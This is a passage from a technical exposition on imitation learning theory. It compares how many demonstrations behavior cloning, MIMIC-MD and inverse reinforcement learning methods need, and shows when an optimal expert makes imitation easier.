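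No algorithm avoids this in general. In Foster and colleagues' proof, the car comes to a fork every $K$ steps and stays on the chosen road until the next fork. The driver takes one road slightly more than half the time, and only one of the two roads gives reward. The learner doesn't know which one, so it can't safely favor either and has to match the driver's frequencies. On at least one version of the task, its gap is at least of order $\sqrt{HK/N}$ with probability at least 1/8, even if it can ask the expert for advice. Setting $K=H$ gives $H/\sqrt N$.

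The words "with probability" matter because averaging over possible datasets can hide the error on any one of them. Rajaraman and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for small tasks with finitely many states, the average gap can shrink at the fast rate even for random experts, because overestimates and underestimates of a frequency cancel. But a learner has only one dataset, and the error on that dataset can still be of order $H/\sqrt N$. Foster and colleagues suspect that the fast average rate won't extend beyond small tasks to general policy classes.

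### What optimality removes

Every driver in this lower bound is far from optimal, since each spends about half the time on a road that pays nothing. An optimal driver could not behave like that. In any state an optimal expert reaches, each action it takes has the highest available value, so

$$Q_h^{\pi^E}(s_h,a_h)=V_h^{\pi^E}(s_h)=V_h^*(s_h).$$

Every term of $\sigma^2$ is then zero, so the slow term vanishes and the fast rate applies again, even if the expert randomizes among equally good actions. The expert doesn't have to be optimal in states it never visits, because the variance is an average over the expert's own drives.

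Foster and colleagues note that the variance is zero for deterministic experts but do not mention optimal experts who randomize. The closest published remark is in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026), which summarizes the earlier lower bound as showing that the $1/\sqrt N$ rate is inevitable if the expert may be suboptimal. The converse follows directly from the variance formula.

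Optimal demonstrations can greatly reduce the number needed. For example, with dense reward, $H=100$ and $\log|\Pi|=10$, a gap of 1 out of 100 requires about $100^2\times 10 = 100{,}000$ demonstrations from a random expert with the largest variance the formula allows, but only about $100\times 10 = 1{,}000$ from an optimal expert. For a gap of 0.1, the numbers are 10 million and 10,000. These estimates ignore constants and the other logarithms.

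Behavior cloning learns faster from optimal demonstrations even though the algorithm does not assume that the expert is optimal, so the speedup comes from the data. The speedup occurs only when the expert randomizes, since cloning a deterministic expert is already fast.

The formula also doesn't require strict optimality. A driver who tosses a coin between two slow roads, each worth 0.6, loses 0.4 at every fork but has zero variance. The formula only requires that the options the expert chooses between be equally good when the expert also drives the rest of the way.

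A short calculation covers near-optimal experts. Suppose that rewards are never negative and that the expert's value is within $\Delta$ of the best. Let $x_h=V_h^*(s_h)-Q_h^*(s_h,a_h)$ be the value the expert gives up at step $h$, so that the $x_h$ add up to at most $\Delta$ on average. Let $g_h=V_h^*(s_h)-V_h^{\pi^E}(s_h)$ be what it is expected to lose from step $h$ onward. Once it has chosen its action, this expected loss becomes $c_h=x_h+\mathbb{E}[g_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h]$. The average of $c_h$ over the expert's choices is $g_h$, so step $h$ contributes $\mathbb{E}[c_h^2]-\mathbb{E}[g_h^2]$ to the variance. Since $c_h$ is at most $R$, its square is at most $2Rx_h+\mathbb{E}[g_{h+1}^2\mid s_h,a_h]$. Summed over the drive, the squares of $g$ cancel from one step to the next, which leaves

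$$\sigma^2\;\le\;2R\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}[x_h]\;\le\;2R\Delta.$$

An expert who loses 1 out of 100 therefore has a variance of at most 200, compared with at most 10,000 for experts in general.

A stricter form of recoverability, which also limits how much better than the expert a single action can be, can make the variance small too. If every action's value is within $\tilde\mu$ of the expert's average in the same state, then $\sigma^2\le\tilde\mu^2H$. The table compares these cases for a gap of 1, with the same numbers as before. The noisy driver is the soft-optimal one with $\beta=5$, who meets the same three-way fork at each of the 100 steps.

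| Expert | Variance $\sigma^2$ | Demonstrations for the slow term | Demonstrations for the fast term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any random expert | at most 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Within 1 of the best value | at most 200 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Recoverable, with $\tilde\mu=1$ | at most 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noisy driver | 0.95 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Optimal, random or not | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The noisy driver loses about 2.5 out of 100 but is still practically as easy to clone as an optimal one, because each bad choice loses only 0.4 and has no later consequences. Experts are difficult to clone when their random choices have large and lasting effects.

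### Other variances

Later work also gives variance-dependent bounds, but not always with the same variance. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) study a learner that can also try actions in the environment. The learner builds a model of the transitions and trains its policy against an estimated reward. If the total reward is at most 1, it needs on the order of $\sigma_E^2\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations for a gap of $\varepsilon$, where $\mathcal R$ is the class of rewards the learner considers and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the expert's total reward.

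That variance includes randomness in the environment. Suppose an optimal driver crosses a drawbridge that is up on half of all mornings, and a raised bridge lowers the total reward by 10. The driver's total reward then has a variance of 25, none of which comes from the driver's choices. So $\sigma_E^2$ can be positive even when the expert is optimal. In their comparison of earlier results, Li and colleagues use the same symbol for the variance in Foster and colleagues' bound, which obscures the case of an optimal expert in a random environment.

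For text generation, where the state is just the text so far, Foster and colleagues show that the error must depend on their variance $\sigma^2$ for each individual expert. For any stochastic expert, they construct a second expert whose expected reward differs by order $\sqrt{\sigma^2/N}$, yet a learner cannot reliably distinguish the two from $N$ demonstrations. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) adapts this argument to a language model that answers a single prompt. The argument applies only once $N$ exceeds a multiple of $R^2/\sigma^2$, which is impossible if $\sigma^2$ is zero, so it doesn't contradict the fast rate for optimal experts.

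### Where the guarantees stop

The bounds assume that the policy class contains the expert's policy. If it doesn't, minimizing the log loss can select a poor policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives an example with two candidate policies. One is badly wrong, but only in a situation that arises in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes. The other is mildly wrong in a situation that is more common by a factor of order $H\log W$, where $W$ limits how improbable a candidate can make the expert's actions. The log loss adds up a penalty for each of the $H$ steps in the rare episodes, so minimizing it selects the policy that is wrong more often. The selected policy's error grows with the horizon, and more data does not help. This can happen even if the expert is optimal.

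When actions are continuous, a clone never reproduces a steering angle exactly. Every drive therefore contains a disagreement, and counting disagreements, as the passenger-seat argument does, no longer helps. The lower bounds in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) hold even if each demonstration is arbitrarily long. Cao and Xie recover a log-loss guarantee by dividing the actions into finitely many bins. Their guarantee requires stable dynamics, so that small deviations die out, and a binned expert policy that varies smoothly with the state. Binning also adds an error that more demonstrations cannot remove.

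Noise in the recorded expert actions is worse still, because an offline learner may then need a number of demonstrations exponential in $H$, according to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*.

### What an optimal expert still costs

Removing the variance leaves the factor $\log|\Pi|$, which can be large if the optimal expert's behavior is complicated. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example. In driving terms, a driver first picks one of 1,000 streets. Half lead to the depot, and the rest lead to a locked gate with two buttons, only one of which opens the gate. The expert driver picks at random among the 500 good streets and always delivers the parcel. The number of ways to choose 500 streets out of 1,000 makes $\log|\Pi|$ about 690.

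An offline learner restricted to this policy class must learn which 500 streets the driver uses, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows in proportion to the number of streets. If it guesses, it picks the wrong street half the time and then the wrong button at the gate half the time, so it misses a quarter of its deliveries. DAgger needs only a few episodes, because it soon reaches the gate, where the driver can show it which button to press.

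A learner that may choose a policy outside the class has a simpler option. It can drive every day down the street it saw in a single recording. That street leads to the depot, so one demonstration is enough. Foster and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, since it covers only learners that stay within the class, although they expect that a more complicated example would extend it. Copying one recording is safe only if the learner knows that the expert is optimal. If the driver sometimes picked a bad street, the learner might repeat that choice forever. The optimality assumption lets the learner settle for one good action, whereas cloning tries to reproduce the expert's whole distribution of actions.

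Even with an optimal expert and only two candidate policies, the worst-case gap is still at least of order $H/N$. Foster and colleagues prove this with a task in which a car starts each day in one of two states and stays there all day. On most days the roads are clear and no action earns a reward. On rare days there is snow, and the expert driver always uses the one of two gears that earns a reward of 1 per step, while the other earns nothing.

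If snow falls on one day in 1,001 and the learner has 1,000 recordings, the probability that none of them contains snow is 0.37. In that case the learner must guess the gear when it snows, and it is wrong half the time on average. With $H=100$, its expected gap is at least 0.018, and this lower bound grows in proportion to the horizon.

Interaction, recoverability and expert optimality don't help in this task. The learner can ask the driver for advice every day, but it learns nothing about snow from advice about clear roads, and it can't make it snow. The task is already recoverable with $\mu=1$, since a single wrong gear lowers the total reward by only 1. Knowing that the expert is optimal doesn't help because each gear is the right one under one of the two possible rewards. Interaction can still help in easier tasks. Foster and colleagues add a side road where the driver's choice of gear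 is visible on any day, and a learner that deliberately goes there identifies the driver's policy within a few episodes. DAgger never goes there, because neither candidate policy does.

The learner in the snow task may also know all the transitions, but this knowledge doesn't help because the car's actions don't affect where it goes.

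## When the environment is known: a proof that optimality helps

In most tasks, unlike the snow task, the car's actions affect where it goes, so a learner that knows the transitions can plan. Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2021 that in this setting an optimal expert can be easier to imitate than an arbitrary one, though their proof covers only very small tasks. The baseline for comparison is the best that such a learner can do without assuming the expert is optimal.

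### Planning a way back

A learner that knows the environment's dynamics can tell, even in a state missing from the demonstrations, which actions lead back to states where the expert's action is known. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. An expert always takes the same action, which sends it to one of $n$ states at random. A small dataset misses some of these states, and a behavioral clone has no basis for choosing an action in them. A learner that tries to visit each state as often as the expert does will choose the expert's action even there, because that action may return it to a recorded state.

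This second learner uses moment matching, which chooses the policy whose visit frequencies are closest to those in the recordings. Many adversarial methods, including GAIL, work this way. Moment matching's weakness is that it treats the recorded frequencies as exact.

Suppose a driver starts the day at one of two depots and always makes the same turn, after which traffic sends the car to a fast or a slow road with equal probability. The car stays on that road for the rest of the day, and only the fast road gives reward. By chance, 55 of 100 recorded drives end up on the slow road. A clone copies the turn and has a gap of zero. A moment matcher is optimized to match the recorded 55%, so if another turn always leads to the slow road, it will sometimes take that turn, even though the recordings show the driver's choice at both depots. Over 100 steps, it loses about 5 units of reward as a result.

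Swamy and colleagues prove that on a task of this kind the gap of a moment matcher is of order $H/\sqrt N$ with constant probability. Training both a clone and a matcher and keeping the better one does not solve the problem, because both can do badly if the environment randomly assigns the learner to a task hard for clones or to one hard for matchers.

### Copying where possible, matching elsewhere

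MIMIC-MD, which Rajaraman and colleagues introduced in 2020 for deterministic experts, combines the two methods. It randomly splits the recordings into halves $D_1$ and $D_2$, then considers only policies that copy the expert's action wherever $D_1$ contains it.

Any such policy behaves exactly like the expert until the car reaches a state that $D_1$ lacks at that step. From then on, call the drive off the record. Only drives that have gone off the record can contribute to the imitation gap:

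$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\le\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\Big|\Pr\nolimits_{\pi^E}\big[\text{off by }t,\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a\big]-\Pr\nolimits_{\hat\pi}\big[\text{off by }t,\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a\big]\Big|.$$

The learner knows the transitions, so it can compute the second probability for any policy. It cannot compute the first, which depends on what the expert does in states missing from $D_1$. But some drives in $D_2$ pass through those states, and the learner can count where they go. MIMIC-MD picks the policy whose off-record frequencies come closest to these counts. The split is necessary because no drive in $D_1$ visits a state missing from $D_1$.

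The rate follows because few drives include a state missing from $D_1$. At each step, the expert is in such a state with probability of order $|S|/N$, as in the analysis of cloning. Over $H$ steps, the fraction of drives that include one is therefore of order $|S|H/N$.

Now consider the counting error at a single step. If a fraction $p_s$ of the expert's drives are off the record and in state $s$, the estimate from $D_2$ is typically wrong by about $\sqrt{p_s/N}$. The total over the states is largest when the off-record drives spread evenly, which gives

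$$\sum_s\sqrt{\frac{p_s}{N}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}\sum_s p_s}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}\cdot\frac{|S|H}{N}}\;=\;\frac{|S|\sqrt H}{N}.$$

Summing the counting error over $H$ steps gives $|S|H^{3/2}/N$. The expert's policy is among the candidates, and it differs from the counts only by this error. MIMIC-MD selects a policy that fits the counts at least as well, so that policy's gap to the expert is at most about twice the error.

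With 10 states, 100 steps and 100,000 recordings, about 1% of drives reach a state that isn't in the recordings, ignoring constants. A clone might lose all 100 units of reward on each of those drives, for an average loss of 1. MIMIC-MD's loss comes only from errors in estimating where those drives go, which add up to about 0.001 per step and 0.1 in total. The improvement is a factor of $\sqrt H = 10$. With little data, when most drives reach unrecorded states, the same calculation gives a bound of $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$, and the guarantee is the smaller of the two bounds.

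Cloning with the log loss can't make this improvement by itself. All deterministic policies that agree with the recordings have the same log loss on them, whatever they do elsewhere, so the loss doesn't determine which one cloning picks. The worst of these policies has a gap that is quadratic in the horizon.

The original version of MIMIC-MD required minimizing a polynomial of degree $H$, which is intractable in general. Rajaraman and colleagues (2021) showed that the algorithm can run efficiently. The algorithm also tolerates a slightly inaccurate model of the environment. According to Li and colleagues, MB-TAIL, a later algorithm by Xu and colleagues (2023), needs the same order of demonstrations without being given a model, because it explores the environment itself.

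### Imitating an expert and estimating its value

In 2020, the best known lower bound for the known-transition setting was of order $|S|H/N$, a factor of $\sqrt H$ below what MIMIC-MD achieves. The 2021 paper showed that, for arbitrary deterministic experts, no algorithm can improve on $H^{3/2}/N$, which matches MIMIC-MD's dependence on the horizon.

The proof turns imitation into an estimation problem. The learner has to estimate the expert's value $J_r(\pi^E)$ under a given reward function $r$, because that value depends on the expert's unrecorded choices. Rajaraman and colleagues show that imitating the expert and estimating its value are about equally hard.

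One direction starts with a good estimator. Suppose the learner can estimate the expert's value under every reward to within $\varepsilon$. Call the estimate $\hat J_r$. It can then choose the policy

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\max_{r}\big(\hat J_r-J_r(\pi)\big),$$

because with known transitions it can compute $J_r(\pi)$ for any policy and reward. The expert's policy would score at most $\varepsilon$ on this criterion, so the chosen policy does too. Its true imitation gap is then at most $2\varepsilon$ under any reward.

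The other direction starts with a good imitator, whose gap is at most $\varepsilon$ under every reward. In particular, it is at most $\varepsilon$ under $r$ and also under the flipped reward $1-r$. The two guarantees say that

$$J_r(\pi^E)-J_r(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_r(\hat\pi)-J_r(\pi^E)\le\varepsilon.$$

The learner can therefore estimate the expert's value to within $\varepsilon$ by computing the imitator's value, so if this estimation is hard, imitation must be hard as well.

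This second direction fails if the expert is optimal for the true reward. A driver who earns the most under $r$ earns the least under $1-r$, so a learner designed for optimal experts has no guarantee under the flipped reward. The gap between the learner's value and the expert's may therefore be smaller than the error in estimating the expert's value.

### A fork that rarely comes up

An example with four states shows where the extra $\sqrt H$ comes from. The states can be pictured as a main road, a fork, a north road and a south road. The car starts on the main road, and at each step there it has a $1/N$ chance of reaching the fork. At the fork the driver chooses north or south, and the car stays on that road until the end. Since the theorem requires $N$ to be at least $6H$, at most one drive in six reaches the fork.

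The driver is deterministic but follows a separate rule at every step, with no pattern across steps. The rule may be to go north at step 17 and south at step 18. For each step, the chance that all $N$ recordings miss the fork is $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 0.37. With $H=100$ and $N=1{,}000$, the learner therefore knows the driver's choice at about 63 steps and has no information about the other 37.

The map doesn't help the learner with these 37 choices. In the ditch task, it would have shown which action was disastrous, but here it shows two ordinary roads, and the learner doesn't know which one is rewarded.

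If independent coin tosses set the driver's rule, the number of norths among 37 tosses typically differs from half by about $\sqrt{37}/2$, or 3. Each choice affects one drive in 1,000, so the driver's probability of being on the north road at the last step has a standard deviation of about 0.003. In general, this standard deviation is of order $\sqrt H/N$.

If the north road gives a reward of 1 per step, these errors add up over the day, since a car that takes the wrong road stays there. The uncertainty in the driver's total reward is of order $H\cdot\sqrt H/N=H^{3/2}/N$, or about 0.17 here. The learner loses reward if it goes north too rarely when the north road is rewarded, or too often when the south road is. Whatever it does, under one of these two rewards its total falls short of the driver's by this order with constant probability. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that three states are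 enough for a lower bound of this order.

### What an optimal driver would do at the fork

If the north road gives a reward and the south road does not, the driver in this example is far from optimal, because going south at half of the steps is a mistake. An optimal driver goes north every time, so a single recorded visit to the fork is enough to show all of the driver's choices there.

If the rewards change over the day, even an optimal driver may switch roads, but only when the rewards still to come on the two roads are nearly equal. Let $G(t)$ be the reward still to come on the north road minus that on the south road, for a car that reaches the fork at step $t$. The driver goes north if $G(t)$ is positive and south if it is negative. Since the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, $G$ changes by at most 1 from one step to the next.

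Suppose the learner fills in each missing choice by copying the driver's choice at the nearest recorded step, $d$ steps away. If the copied choice is wrong, $G$ has changed sign within $d$ steps, so $|G(t)|$ is at most $d$. The mistake adds at most $d$ to the gap on one drive in $N$. The average of $d$ over all steps, counting recorded steps as zero, is about 0.43, because long runs of missing steps are rare. The expected gap is therefore at most about $0.43H/N$.

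With 100 steps and 1,000 recordings, this is about 0.04, compared with a typical error of 0.17 for the patternless driver. With 10,000 steps and 60,000 recordings, the figures are about 0.07 and 2.9. Assuming optimality rules out the hard case, because a driver can't be optimal if its choices matter a great deal and have no pattern.

### A gap that cannot be negative

That calculation depends on this town's layout. Rajaraman and colleagues use optimality in a way that doesn't require tracking when the driver switches. They rely on the fact that nobody can outperform an optimal expert, so the imitation gap is never below zero.

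For an arbitrary expert, an average gap of zero can hide a shortfall of 3 on half of all possible datasets, offset by a surplus of 3 on the other half. With an optimal expert, a surplus is impossible. If the average gap is small, the gap must be small on most datasets. Markov's inequality makes this precise:

$$\Pr\big[J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\ge x\big]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\big]}{x}\qquad\text{for any }x>0.$$

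An average gap of 0.01 means the gap exceeds 0.1 on at most a tenth of datasets. The learner's task is now easier because it only has to avoid falling short on average, and no longer has to estimate the driver's behavior accurately on each dataset.

At the fork, a simple policy achieves this. Let $T$ be the set of steps at which the recordings show the driver's choice. At every other step, the learner goes north with probability

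$$\hat p=\frac{\text{number of steps in }T\text{ at which the driver goes north}}{|T|}.$$

If the recordings show the driver's choice at 63 steps and the driver goes north at 42 of them, the learner goes north two-thirds of the time at the remaining 37. Every step is equally likely to be missing, so on average the driver goes north at the same fraction of missing steps as recorded ones. The learner's average probability of ending the day on the north road therefore equals the driver's, unless no recording reaches the fork, which is very unlikely.

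This is enough if only the last step pays. If every step can pay, the learner also has to be on the right road at the right time. A driver who goes north at the fork all morning and south all afternoon has an overall fraction of one-half, which is wrong for both parts of the day. The full proof therefore pools over blocks of about $\log(NH)$ steps. Blocks of this length are long enough that the recordings almost certainly show at least one choice in each. At any moment, the blocks already completed balance out on average, and the current block can contribute an error of at most about $\log(NH)/N$. Over $H$ steps, the average gap is at most of order

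$$\frac{H\log(NH)}{N}.$$

For an optimal driver, the same bound holds with any fixed probability below 1, up to a constant factor. The average gap is just as small for the patternless driver, but the gap on a particular dataset can still be of order $H^{3/2}/N$.

The pooled policy neither infers nor discards rewards. It computes the same fractions from the same recordings whether the driver is good or bad, so the reduction in its worst likely gap comes from the data being optimal. Knowing that the expert is optimal matters to whoever chooses the algorithm, because they can then accept a policy that is right only on average.

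### Three states and a reward at the end

MIMIC-MIXTURE applies to any task with three states in which only the last step gives a reward, provided that the expert is optimal. Like MIMIC-MD, it first copies the expert where the recordings show what to do. It then takes each possible final state in turn as a target and builds a policy for it by mixing policies that agree with the recordings. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that its imitation gap is of order $1/N$, regardless of the horizon. Without the optimality assumption, the gap in such tasks is at least of order $\sqrt H/N$ with constant probability, whatever the algorithm.

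The fork shows why a rate of $1/N$ is plausible. If only the last step gives reward and the two roads differ in value, an optimal driver takes the same road at every step, so one recorded visit shows which road is better. Suppose a fraction $q$ of drives reach the fork. All $N$ recordings miss it with probability $(1-q)^N$, and a wrong guess then lowers the expected reward by at most $q$. The expected loss is therefore at most $q(1-q)^N$, which never exceeds about $0.37/N$, however long the drive. When more drives reach the fork, a wrong guess can lose more reward, but the recordings are also less likely to miss it.

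These amounts are small in absolute terms, however. The total reward here is at most 1, and the lower bound for arbitrary experts applies when $N$ is at least $6H$, so $\sqrt H/N$ is at most $1/(6\sqrt H)$, or about 0.017 for a horizon of 100. A learner with this much data is already close to the expert, whether or not the expert is optimal.

### How long the horizon must be

When every step can give a reward, the rate is $H^{3/2}/N$ for an arbitrary expert and $H\log(NH)/N$ for an optimal one. The table gives these rates without constant factors or the dependence on the number of states.

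| | $H=100$, $N=1{,}000$ | $H=10{,}000$, $N=60{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any expert, unknown transitions: $H^2/N$ | 10 | 1,667 |
| Any expert, known transitions: $H^{3/2}/N$ | 1 | 17 |
| Optimal expert at the fork, known transitions: $H\log(NH)/N$ | 1.15 | 3.4 |

At a horizon of 100, the guarantee for optimal experts is no better than the one for arbitrary experts, because the logarithm is larger than $\sqrt{100}$. If $N=6H$, the two orders cross at a horizon of about 135. At 10,000 steps, the guarantee for optimal experts is about five times smaller. Knowing the transitions helps much more, reducing the order of the gap a hundredfold at this horizon.

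Part of the logarithm comes from the method of proof. Copying the nearest recorded choice avoids it at the fork, and by that calculation an optimal driver is about four times easier to imitate at 100 steps and about forty times easier at 10,000. Neither method could do much better in general, because the snow task has an optimal expert and known transitions, and its gap is still at least of order $H/N$.

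The differences are again modest as a share of the total reward. A gap of 17 out of 10,000 is 0.17%, and a gap of 3.4 is 0.034%. They matter in tasks where a tiny loss is unacceptable or where demonstrations are expensive, because an optimal expert also reduces the number of recordings the learner needs to reach a given gap. According to the formulas, a gap of 1 at a horizon of 10,000 requires about a million recordings from an arbitrary expert and about 215,000 from an optimal one.

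### Towns with more than a few states

The theorems show that optimality can help, but they cover only a fork in a four-state town and three-state tasks with a final reward. MIMIC-MIXTURE builds its policy for one target state at a time. In a larger task, the reward may assign different values to many states, and a policy with the right chance of reaching one of them may not have the right chance of reaching the others.

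For larger tasks, the obvious goal is a gap of order $|S|H/N$ for every optimal expert, and no smaller gap can be guaranteed in general. Suppose the snow task had many kinds of weather instead of two, each rare, lasting all day and requiring different gear. The expert is optimal, but the learner loses about half the day's reward whenever the weather is of a kind missing from the recordings. MIMIC-MD guarantees a gap of at most order $|S|H^{3/2}/N$ for optimal experts, as it does for all deterministic ones. Rajaraman and colleagues left open whether an algorithm that exploits optimality can remove the remaining factor of $\sqrt H$.

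Later work has mostly extended MIMIC-MD in other directions. In large or continuous state spaces, the learner may never see the same state twice, so it is hard to say where the expert's action is known. In their other 2021 paper, Rajaraman and colleagues study experts who choose actions by a linear score with $d$ features. Their learner must output a classifier and a set of states where the classifier is certain to be right. For two actions and evenly spread features, they show that the smallest achievable share of states outside this set is of order $d^{3/2}/N$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $d/N$ in a small task with $d$ states. If the reward is also linear in the features, the resulting imitation gap is of order $H^{3/2}d^{5/4}/N$.

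Swamy and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test of whether an action is known with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Their method, replay estimation, trains a clone and runs it many times in a simulator. Simulated drives count toward the expert's estimated visit frequencies as long as confidence in the clone's actions is high, and recorded drives supply the rest. A moment matcher then imitates the combined estimate. In practice, the learner can train several clones and treat disagreement among them as low confidence. In simulated walking and hopping tasks with added noise, the method improved on plain moment matching.

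In small tasks, replay estimation has the same $H^{3/2}/N$ guarantee as MIMIC-MD. Swamy and colleagues call this guarantee optimal, which is correct for arbitrary deterministic experts. Their theorem assumes that the class of possible rewards is symmetric, meaning it contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$. An expert can be optimal for both only if every policy earns the same reward, so the guarantee does not use the expert's optimality and does not answer the 2021 question.

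I know of no published answer to that question. In October 2025, Li and colleagues compared known results and listed nothing better than the $H^{3/2}$ dependence for small tasks with deterministic experts and dense rewards, though they did not treat optimal experts as a separate case.

The theory also has a gap for optimal experts who randomize. MIMIC-MD relies on a single recording to reveal the expert's action in a state. For stochastic experts, Rajaraman and colleagues could offer only the quadratic guarantee of cloning in 2020, even with known transitions. If a driver tosses a coin to choose between two roads, a learner that must reproduce the driver's visit frequencies has more to estimate, even if both roads are equally good.

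## How inverse reinforcement learning builds in the assumption

The algorithms that benefit from an optimal expert in these proofs never infer a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning does, but most of its methods don't rely on the expert-optimality assumption, even though the usual goal is to find a reward under which the expert is optimal. Whether a method relies on the assumption depends largely on which rewards it considers.

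### One template and its set of rewards

In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues described many of these methods with a single template. The learner uses the recordings to estimate the expert's value $\hat J_r$ under each candidate reward $r$, and chooses

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big(\hat J_r-J_r(\pi)\big).$$

The inner maximum is the most a policy falls short of the expert under any candidate reward. The learner picks the policy that makes this shortfall smallest. The reduction from imitation to value estimation used the same criterion with every reward between 0 and 1 as a candidate. The set $\mathcal R$ of candidate rewards can be smaller and can depend on the recordings, as long as it contains the true reward.

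Suppose a driver tosses a coin to choose between the north and south roads and takes north on 55 of 100 recorded days. If $\mathcal R$ contains every reward between 0 and 1, a learner that always goes north has a worst shortfall of 0.45, which occurs when the south road has reward 1 and the north road has reward 0. The worst shortfall is zero only if the learner takes north 55% of the time and south 45%.

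Now let $\mathcal R$ contain only the rewards under which the driver is optimal. The driver takes both the north and south roads, so the two must be worth the same, and the center road can't be worth more. A learner that always goes north, or always goes south, now has a shortfall of zero under every candidate, so it no longer has to match how often the driver takes each road. As with copying a single recording, this is safe only if the driver really is optimal.

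The unrestricted case works the same way in larger tasks. The worst reward pays 1 wherever the expert's occupancy measure exceeds the learner's and 0 everywhere else, so

$$\max_{r}\big(J_r(\pi^E)-J_r(\pi)\big)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\max\big\{0,\;d_h^{\pi^E}(s,a)-d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\big\}.$$

This is zero only if the two occupancy measures are equal. When all bounded rewards are allowed, the template therefore amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure, and it works equally well for good and bad experts.

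Restricting the set does not always change the answer. Suppose the learner knows the whole policy of a deterministic expert. This expert is optimal under a reward of 1 for each action that matches its own and 0 for any other. Only a policy that matches the expert in every state it visits can achieve the maximum total reward of $H$, so the template returns the expert's behavior with either set. Knowing that the expert is optimal can change the result only if the expert randomizes or if the recordings leave part of its policy unknown.

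### Rewards made of features

The early methods assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For the delivery driver, the features might be punctuality, smoothness and fuel economy. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the vector of policy $\pi$'s expected feature totals over an episode, so that the policy's value under weights $w$ is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Ho and Ermon (2016) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that two well-known methods of this kind differ only in which weights they allow.

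Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning (2004) allows any weights of length at most 1, positive or negative. The worst shortfall is then the distance between the two feature vectors:

$$\max_{\|w\|_2\le1}w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi^E)-\mu(\pi)\big)=\big\|\mu(\pi^E)-\mu(\pi)\big\|_2.$$

Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic version (2007) allows only non-negative weights that add up to 1, so the designer has to know in advance that more of each feature is better. The worst shortfall is then the largest shortfall on any single feature:

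$$\max_{w\ge0,\;\sum_i w_i=1}w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi^E)-\mu(\pi)\big)=\max_i\big(\mu_i(\pi^E)-\mu_i(\pi)\big).$$

Suppose the driver scores 60, 70 and 50 on the three features, and another policy scores 70, 80 and 60. Under feature matching, the other policy is 17.3 away from the driver, so it ranks below an exact copy. Under the game-theoretic version, it ranks above the copy because it scores 10 points higher than the driver on every feature, which makes its worst shortfall −10.

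Neither set of weights depends on what the expert does, so neither method needs an optimal expert, but each needs the true reward to come from weights in its set. If customers also care whether fragile parcels arrive intact and no feature measures this, a policy can match the driver on all three features and still break those parcels.

These methods can nevertheless look as if they assumed optimality. Both the possible occupancy measures and the allowed weights form convex sets, so the minimum and the maximum can trade places:

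$$\min_\pi\max_w\, w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi^E)-\mu(\pi)\big)=-\min_w\Big(\max_\pi\, w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu(\pi^E)\Big).$$

The bracket on the right is the reward the expert loses by not being optimal for $w$. On the left, the learner looks for a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every weighting. This is the same problem as the one on the right, inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner looks for the weighting under which the expert comes closest to being optimal. In the example, the driver loses at least 10 under every allowed weighting, so the learner can beat the driver by that much. If the driver were optimal for some allowed weighting, both sides would be zero.

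Maximum-margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, relies on optimality more directly. It searches for weights under which the expert beats every other policy, and the more a policy differs from the expert, the larger the required margin. In simplified form, for a single task, it solves

$$\min_w\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2+\max_\pi\big[w\cdot\mu(\pi)+L(\pi)\big]-w\cdot\mu(\pi^E),$$

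where $L(\pi)$ measures how much $\pi$ differs from the expert and is zero for the expert itself. A route through the wrong district must score much worse than the driver's route, but a slightly early lane change may score almost as well. The margin also rules out the trivial answer $w=0$, under which every policy ties. Because the method penalizes a violated margin instead of forbidding it, it still returns a reward when the expert isn't optimal for any weights.

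### Treating imperfection as noise

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes a soft-optimal expert. Written in terms of rewards, the version that Ho and Ermon use solves

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(\max_\pi\big[J_r(\pi)+\mathrm{Ent}(\pi)\big]-J_r(\pi^E)\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}(\pi)$ is the expected total entropy of the policy's choices, a measure of how random they are. The scale of the reward plays the role of $\beta$, since doubling every reward makes the bonus for randomness matter half as much. The bracket is never smaller than the expert's own entropy, and it equals that entropy only if the expert is soft-optimal for $r$. A reward of zero everywhere therefore no longer explains every expert. It explains only one who chooses uniformly at random.

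The bracket also has a simpler form. Let $\pi^r$ be the soft-optimal policy for $r$. The logarithm of its probability for an action is the action's soft value minus the soft value of the state, and when these differences are added up over an episode, the intermediate values cancel. What remains is

$$\max_\pi\big[J_r(\pi)+\mathrm{Ent}(\pi)\big]-J_r(\pi^E)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E^{\pi^E}\Big[\log\frac{1}{\pi^r_h(a_h\mid s_h)}\Big].$$

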